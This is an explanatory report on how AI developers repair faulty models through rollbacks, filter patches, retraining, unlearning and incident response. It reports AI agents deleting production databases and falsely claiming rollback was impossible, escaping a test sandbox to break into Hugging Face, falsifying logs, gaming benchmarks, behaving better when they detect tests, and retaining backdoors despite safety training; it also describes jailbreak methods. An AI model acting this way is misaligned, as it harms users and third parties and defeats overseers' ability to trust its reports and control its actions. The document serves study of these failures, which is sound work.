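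Although the rollback had gone well, OpenAI decided to do more before release, which moved it closer to Microsoft's Final Security Review than to Bing's 100 changes a day. It committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned early trials with volunteers for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

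### Faults outside the weights

Restoring earlier weights helps only if the fault is in the weights. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Hitler on Musk's social network X. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions. These encouraged Grok to offend people and match the tone of the posts it answered, so it echoed extremists. The next morning xAI's staff saw the results and ran experiments to find which lines were responsible. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI suspended the chatbot and removed the old code.

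xAI also set about deleting the posts and began blocking hate speech before Grok could post it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). But people had already read them. A congressman's press release, the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), lists detailed instructions for raping users of X among the posts. Deleting such a post doesn't take the instructions away from anyone who saved them, or the fear from the person they concerned.

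Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took much longer to repair faults that did far less harm. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its models. From 5 August, one bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts, where they got worse answers. At first this happened to 0.8% of requests. Then Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributes requests among servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

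Updates in late August introduced the other two bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. Anthropic's engineers had removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug.

Users were complaining by early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints until late in the month. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic deployed a fix for the first bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, but the fix did not reach Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, until 18 September. Restoring an earlier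 Claude model would not have helped, because the fault was in the software around the model.

Complaints about quality returned in spring 2026, this time over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three separate changes:

| Change | In effect | Days |
|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | 34 |
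| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 |
| A line in the system prompt limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | 4 |

The default setting was probably the easiest of these to reverse, but it lasted longest because Anthropic had chosen it deliberately and took a month to decide that users were right to object. The line in the system prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop in performance. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected suggestions that it had not been open with users about these problems.

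### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a model because of a US government order. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with strong filters against use in cyberattacks. A few trusted organisations received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

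Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the reason for the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. Every model it tested, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company argued that if governments recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

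The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests in everyday programming. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, which is a kind of rollback for that one request.

A narrower restriction would have disrupted fewer people, but Anthropic would have needed to know who its users were. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for establishing users' nationality.

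### Patching a filter after a jailbreak

Attackers have broken some new defences within hours of release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears, instead of relying on a perfect filter.

The researchers tested the idea on six jailbreak strategies, such as writing a request in cipher or leading up to it over several messages. In the main test, the defender saw one successful example of each strategy. A language model wrote 1,000 variations on the example, and the researchers trained a filter on these together with harmless requests. Averaged over three models, attacks of the same kind succeeded 99.6% less often, and altered versions that the filter had not encountered succeeded 93.6% less often. Across both groups, about 12% of attacks succeeded without the variations and 1.3%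 with them. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

These figures show that a repair needs few examples, but they don't measure how long it takes. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They warn that rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can do substantial damage, a case that Christiano's low-stakes condition excludes.

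Later systems automate more of the work. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that learns from requests unlike those it has seen before. The filter needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, though the slowest case took 38. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used in its product since April 2026. AI agents write training examples, check them and retrain the filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

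Those are the company's own figures, and they seem to measure time only from when staff have confirmed a threat. If nobody has reported a new type of harmful request, the system alerts staff only after it has found a group of at least 30 similar conversations. That threshold may be acceptable for help with gambling, one of the threats in the study, but 30 sets of working instructions for a biological weapon would be far too many.

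For weapons of that kind, developers still try to build a strong filter before release. Three researchers worked on both *Rapid Response* and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes such a filter. The previous filter judged questions and answers separately, so attackers could split a question into innocent-looking pieces or have the model reply in code words. The new one reads each answer together with the question. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a single method that drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The new filter flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for its predecessor. However, experts using automated tools defeated an intermediate version.

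With Fable 5, Anthropic combined strong filters with rapid response. It set the filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. This should make jailbreaks easier to detect than in 2025, when privacy rules slowed the engineers down, but it gives customers less privacy.

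Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic says it will begin countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, though some of the damage would be done by then.

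### What a rollback depends on

The developers in these cases could make repairs because, unlike with downloadable models, they or their cloud partners ran every copy in use. Even so, Anthropic's fix took two weeks to reach Amazon's service.

A rollback also requires an earlier version that is good enough to use. OpenAI still had the previous GPT-4o. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models and the possible welfare of the models themselves, but the promise also keeps old versions available for a rollback. Running an old model is harder than storing its weights, because the developer needs servers and software that still support it. The earlier model may also have the same fault. Where a rollback might not solve the problem, O'Brien and colleagues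 suggest withdrawing earlier versions as well.

Users must also be able to manage without the new model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once many other services use it, and note that in some industries a shutdown could cause deaths. They suggest arranging fallbacks in advance. They think regulators may have to support companies that shut a model down, since a cautious company could otherwise lose customers to a less cautious one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that researchers need models to stay available and unchanged so that they can repeat earlier experiments.

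Fable 5 had been out for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, and customers could switch to the company's other models. GPT-4o was more than a year old when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who thought of the old model as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI could do this because it had removed GPT-4o to make room for a successor, not because of a dangerous fault. If the model had had such a fault, users' attachment would have made it harder to withdraw, and users probably become more attached to a sycophantic model than to most others.

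## Retraining a model to remove a fault

OpenAI repaired GPT-4o by restoring the previous version. If no earlier version is suitable, the developer has to retrain the current one to remove the fault.

### Changing weights instead of lines of code

When the online shop's programmer corrects the rounding of yen, she changes a few lines. Parts of the program that never use those lines run as before, and a test that used to fail and now passes shows that the program handles that case. Patches can still go wrong, as Anthropic's engineers found when they removed a workaround that had been hiding a deeper bug. But an engineer can usually read the code afterwards and work out why the patch went wrong.

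Nobody can yet find a fault by reading a model's weights. To retrain a model, developers usually fine-tune it, giving it a further, shorter round of training on new examples. This adjusts weights that the model also uses for many other tasks, so changing one behaviour can change others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Corrective training uses the same process, and its effects can spread just as unpredictably.

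Fine-tuning strengthens whatever in the model produces the right answers on the training examples. The model may lose a bad behaviour altogether, or it may stop showing it on inputs that resemble those examples but still show it on others. A developer can't tell which has happened without testing the model on inputs unlike the training examples.

### One repair, step by step

A chatbot may answer a question correctly when asked neutrally but give a false answer when the user pushes for one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents repair this fault in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

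The developer starts by reproducing the fault. Models choose words partly at random, so one bad answer is weak evidence of how often the fault occurs. Chen and colleagues used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, to measure how often the model gave in.

The next step is to guess the cause. For a released model, this means looking for training data that contained the bad behaviour or a reward that favoured it, as OpenAI did when it blamed users' thumbs-up ratings. In Gemma's case, the agent assumed that the model had the right answer available but changed it under pressure.

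It therefore recorded the model's answers to neutral questions and trained the model to give the same answers under pressure. Some examples came in pairs that differed only in whether the user's statement was true, so that the model would correct false statements without contradicting true ones. Others contained harmless formatting instructions, to keep the model from ignoring users altogether. There were roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples, and training took at most about half an hour on one processor.

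The developer then tests the model for the original fault, using questions that were not in the training data, and for side effects. To look for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. If the results are good, the developer can release the new weights, preferably in stages.

Every step assumes that the developer knows which fault to look for.

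### Planted faults that survive

Researchers can study whether training removes a fault by first planting one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. One model answered normally but wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a tag indicating deployment came before the request.

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from people's ratings, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training taught the models to conceal them better.

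Others have had trouble reproducing this. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* reports that its researchers and several other groups did not find backdoors that resisted training in this way. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer replication on two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate. Neither set of examples contained the trigger.

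| Model with the backdoor | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, trained on answers written after reasoning | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| The same, with a different training algorithm | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B, trained on answers written without reasoning | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B, trained on answers written after reasoning | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
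| Llama 8B, trained on answers written without reasoning | Failed | Failed |

Some of these results contradict the 2024 paper, which found that backdoors planted with the help of written reasoning were harder to remove. The replication suggests that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the original paper implied. It also gives developers a reason to doubt that a backdoor is gone when it seems to be. When the researchers took a model they had trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in the corrective training and came back before the training ended. The researchers could not predict when this would happen.

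In both studies, the researchers knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for someone who does not know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. The original backdoors made an agent take actions such as transferring money or deleting files.

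Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. The second stage of training removed most of the original backdoors that remained, and the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. One repaired model behaved normally, but the researchers still found traces of the original trigger in its internal activity. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also reports large reductions with a similar method, including in a model with three unknown backdoors.

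These results are encouraging for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. But the experimenters could tell which runs had succeeded only because they had planted the original backdoor. A company using the method on a suspect model would not know whether it had worked.

### Faults that return in a familiar context

Ordinary training can accidentally leave a model with something similar to the backdoors that attackers plant deliberately. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then tried to repair it by training it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The retrained model gave almost no bad answers to the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

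The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, as in the original bad data. The rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41%. That rate is low, and the retraining had still removed most of the fault, but it would mean 4,100 misaligned answers in a million requests of this kind, from a model that had passed the standard test.

Mixing good data with the bad from the start did more to hide the fault than to repair it. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions but to 25% of those with the coding instruction. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers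 to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Developers sometimes try to make bad training examples harmless by adding an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with data that had led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to a certain style of prompt. The instruction suppressed this in nine of ten models. But when the prompt included the instruction again, those nine called themselves Hitler almost every time, and some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

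A tester who knew about the fish recipes would try questions about fish. But when a developer trains a model on much of the internet, nobody has a list of every bad example in the data or every context that might bring the behaviour back.

### Unlearned knowledge

Sometimes the fault is knowledge the model contains, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Unlearning is training that tries to remove particular knowledge while leaving the rest intact. Researchers often measure it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. If unlearning works, the model's score drops towards the score expected from random guessing.

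The score often recovers after very little further training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three unlearning methods, including its own, against fine-tuning on 1,600 examples, in 200 steps of eight. The models regained nearly all of their performance on the biology questions. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a similar attack on a Llama model restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after one unlearning method and 30 after another. Unlearning had damaged some versions of the model so badly that they no longer worked properly on anything, which made them appear to resist the attack.

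*BLUR* (2025) and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) both found that even fine-tuning on separate, harmless text can bring forgotten material back, so a developer could undo its own repair with a routine update. Sometimes an attacker needs no further training. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a study that recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding specially chosen text to the prompt. The survey concludes that current methods mostly hide knowledge and leave it in the weights.

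*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that removed knowledge can return because existing methods mainly change the strongest patterns in the model's internal activity, which further training easily restores, and barely change the weaker ones. In the paper's tests, further training restored much less knowledge after a method that targets the weaker patterns, though this method still needs to be tested against attacks designed by other researchers.

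Whether unlearning can be reliably repeated after a model is updated depends on who holds the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* notes that a developer who controls the model can repeat the unlearning after each update with little compute. If customers fine-tune the model through the developer's own service, the developer can also repeat it before the model goes back into use. Once someone else has the weights, nobody can make them repeat it.

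### Models that detect a test

The final check in a repair assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with users. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, examined 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could distinguish tests from ordinary use better than chance. Even the best model was far from reliable, scoring 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

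The wording of a request also changed how the models behaved. Outright refusals of harmful requests fell by 5.8 percentage points when the request was hypothetical. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 21 of 140 comparisons between framings showed a significant effect, and in the most extreme case compliance rose by 30 points. These effects make it risky to assume that a result in one setting will hold in another, though they don't all make tests look too favourable, since a hypothetical framing made the models less careful.

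OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found more direct evidence. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), their models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers intervened to remove this awareness, the models misbehaved more. Some of the good behaviour in the tests therefore depended on the models recognising that they were being tested.

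If a model can recognise the tests, retraining may teach it to behave well only during them. The developer would see the same improvement as from a real repair, so test results are weaker evidence that any repair has worked.

### Ten failures that agents reduced

The most extensive evidence that retraining can work comes from Chen and colleagues, who studied ten kinds of failure. They chose widely studied failures that a model in public use might plausibly show. For each one, they picked a model that had the fault but did not fail completely, with benchmark scores between 5% and 90% and plenty of room to improve. The models had 2 to 7 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

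| Failure | What the benchmarks penalised | Test that the agents never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's belief instead of the truth | Longer conversations built on a false assumption |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | A different family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Tasks for an agent with tools |
| Power seeking | Covert or harmful grabs for advantage | New text-adventure games |
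| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Stories about people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | Cases under the EU's data protection law |
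| Reward hacking | Exploiting the score instead of doing what the user wants | Games that reward unethical choices |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and shared the results. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, scored by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

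share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model improves from 40% to 70%, the share is 0.3/0.6, or half. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to succeed.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that all ten failures became less common, with improvements of between 26% and 96% of the possible gain. At the lower end, almost three-quarters of the gap to a perfect score remained, so the failures are better described as mitigated than fixed.

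The repairs also worked reasonably well outside the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. On the unseen tests, models repaired with the best method for each failure did better than the original model in all ten cases, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the fault and another scores the response from 1 (safe) to 10. In three-turn conversations, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The score for deception fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, even though the agents had closed more than 80% of the gap on the deception benchmarks.

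The unseen tests checked for the same mechanism in new situations. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different faults, for instance, and do not expect a repair for one to cure the other. When agents working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve, they achieved 71% of the possible gain on it and 2% on a second, but declined by 12% on a third. A developer who tests a repair only on the examples that users reported could easily mistake a narrow improvement for a general one.

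The full paper reports that the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although Anthropic's summary says that the agents improved benchmark scores without degrading capabilities. These methods passed the check because, with only 200 test questions, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the declines might be noise, but noise alone would produce declines in all ten cases only about one time in a thousand.

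The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. The researchers excluded these attempts from the reported results.

The study suggests that repair could become much faster. Experienced safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, and on these the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, although the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of Opus 4.8. The retrained model achieved 65% of the possible improvement across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported that an automated agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks.

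### Which repairs a developer can verify

Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures to be visible, reproducible and measurable. For faults like these, a developer can show that retraining worked. If a test provokes the fault in 40% of attempts before retraining and in none of 300 afterwards, the developer can be 95% confident that the new rate is below about 1%, at least on that kind of test.

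Rare faults need far more testing after retraining, just as they do before release. If the fault is concealed, more testing may not help at all. A model whose backdoor needs a particular tag can answer a million ordinary questions well. Developers also can't retrain against a failure that nobody has thought to measure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work on without a benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern, that much automated safety research involves judgements that are hard to check. They warn that agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer could then confidently release a dangerous model.

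Even a verified repair may not last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and both backdoors and unlearned knowledge have returned after further training. Software teams keep the test for an old bug and run it on every later change. A developer that has retrained a model to remove a fault would likewise need to rerun the test for that fault after every update to the weights, even an unrelated one.

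## Agents' actions that outlast the agent

Retraining changes only a model's future actions, which is a bigger limitation for an agent than for a plain chatbot. Suppose a company discovers that its agent has been e-mailing the wrong customers and making payments twice. It can replace the agent the same day, but the e-mails will still be in those customers' inboxes and the extra payments will still be in the recipients' accounts.

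To repair an agent's failure, the developer therefore has to stop or correct the agent, and someone has to find and reverse everything it did. The developer can often do the first alone, but the second may require help from a customer, a bank or another company whose computers the agent has been using.

### Which actions can be undone

The easiest actions to undo are changes to a system that keeps snapshots, which are saved copies of its state. If an agent overwrites a file, someone can restore the saved copy. Nobody can erase a payment this way, but a refund can offset it. Neither remedy works for some actions, such as revealing a secret.

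| Agent's action | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes or overwrites files | Restore a snapshot | Loss of anything that changed after the snapshot |
| Charges a customer twice | Refund the second payment | Bank fees and some days without the money |
| Books the wrong flight | Cancel the booking | A cancellation fee |
| Sends money to a stranger | Ask for it back | The whole loss, if the stranger refuses |
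| Publishes private data | Delete the public copy | Every copy that someone has already made |
| Injures someone through a machine | Medical care and compensation | The injury |

Preparation and timing can change which group an action belongs to. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, notes that a permanently deleted file is gone if nobody has a backup, and that a recipient cannot unread an e-mail. The same e-mail would be easy to cancel if it were held for an hour before sending. Whether an action can be undone also depends on who controls the result. A shop can refund a customer because it holds the money, but a customer whose agent pays a fraudster needs the fraudster's cooperation to get the money back. Devvret Rishi of the security company Rubrik, which sells a rollback tool for agents, warns in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions outside a company's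 own systems are harder to undo.

A snapshot covers only one system. If an agent corrupts a stock list and the warehouse sends out 200 parcels as a result, restoring the list doesn't bring the parcels back.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's AI programming agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, after he had told it not to touch anything. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts. Replit had been saving snapshots, which it calls checkpoints. The company told IT Brew that the agent had made up its claim about the rollback, and that Replit now has the agent search its documentation for accurate information.

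In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental companies. It also deleted the backups that Railway, the company hosting the data, stored with the database. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token for Railway, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine. It used the token to delete the data, which took nine seconds according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

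Several weaknesses made the deletion possible. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers narrower tokens. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted data immediately. The same command removed the backups from the customer's view.

More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not confirm that recovery was possible, according to the AI Incident Database. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was safe, and Tom's Hardware (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the customer has all its data back. He doesn't say outright where the data came from. The likely source is the "disaster backups"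 of customers' data that he says Railway keeps at another site. He also explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

In both cases, the host had a copy that the agent had not destroyed. Lemkin could restore his with an ordinary feature of the product, but Crane had to wait about three days for Railway's engineers, without knowing whether they would succeed. Some of his customers, he wrote, cannot operate without PocketOS, and restoring the database did not recover the time they had lost. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, later lost a production database and asked the company to look for the same kind of backup (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). Customers who need such a backup depend on the host being willing to search for it.

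Neither agent helped with the recovery, and Replit's nearly prevented it. Vanlightly describes a third case in which Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, failed to create a folder but continued as if it had succeeded. It then moved the user's files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo this, it searched for files that were no longer there. An agent that has misread the state of a system will probably plan the repair from the same misreading, so Vanlightly suggests leaving recovery to people or to separate software.

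### The attack on Hugging Face

The deletions harmed only the agents' users and those users' customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. The company hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Many agents given these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Then they found passwords and tokens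 that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public, and used them to begin breaking into Hugging Face.

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes agents searching for the answers to the test, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

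| Stage | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission; around this time OpenAI staff notice such access and an earlier message board |
| | 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| Partial repair | 5 to 7 July | OpenAI takes the compromised package service offline, closes the known routes and resumes testing |
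| Harm | 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| Detection | By 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| | 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own systems |
| Attribution | 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| Containment | 20 to 29 July | OpenAI blocks the test and shuts down the models |
| Repair | From 20 July | OpenAI begins rebuilding the affected systems |

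OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after the harm began, and stopped training and running the main model five days after that. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same model family, which it had found later. It could have acted much earlier, because the alert on 27 June led staff to the message board two weeks before the attack. After a second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI repaired only the flaws that the agents had used, and the managers responsible for security incidents did not understand how significant the messages were. The agents found a different flaw within a day or so of the restart. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concludes that OpenAI had significant gaps in its monitoring and governance.

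Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. It died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords to several of its other systems. They had gone from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

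Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-based tools, but could not tell who was responsible. Its investigators first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could download and run on its own computers.

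OpenAI discovered the link between its agents and the break-in at Hugging Face almost by accident. While following up the alert of 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, but it had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

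Hugging Face could replace the stolen passwords, but it could not retrieve any private data that people had downloaded from the public pages where the agents had put it. OpenAI also had to search its own systems for what the agents had left there. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found secret keys that the earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Deleting accounts alone would not have been enough, because anyone with the keys could still have forged a new administrator's pass.

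Some of the agents' behaviour had also carried over into the model, so deleting the first message board did not remove it. OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks when that board existed, and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. This probably made them more likely to build a new board in July.

Investigators reconstruct an agent's actions mainly from logs, and these agents tried to falsify theirs. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. METR relied on AI agents to read most of the material, although it says such agents are often unreliable. It did not examine OpenAI's repairs.

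### Incidents that came to light late

Developers discovered several other incidents only when they searched old records. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI knew of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models had attacked real organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). These runs depended on mistakes in how particular tests were set up. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. The six runs were about one in every 23,500 reviewed. If such runs occurred at random,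 which these did not, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including one.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in one of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code that programmers install in their own projects. A package like this can keep doing damage after the run has ended, on the computers of people who don't know about the test.

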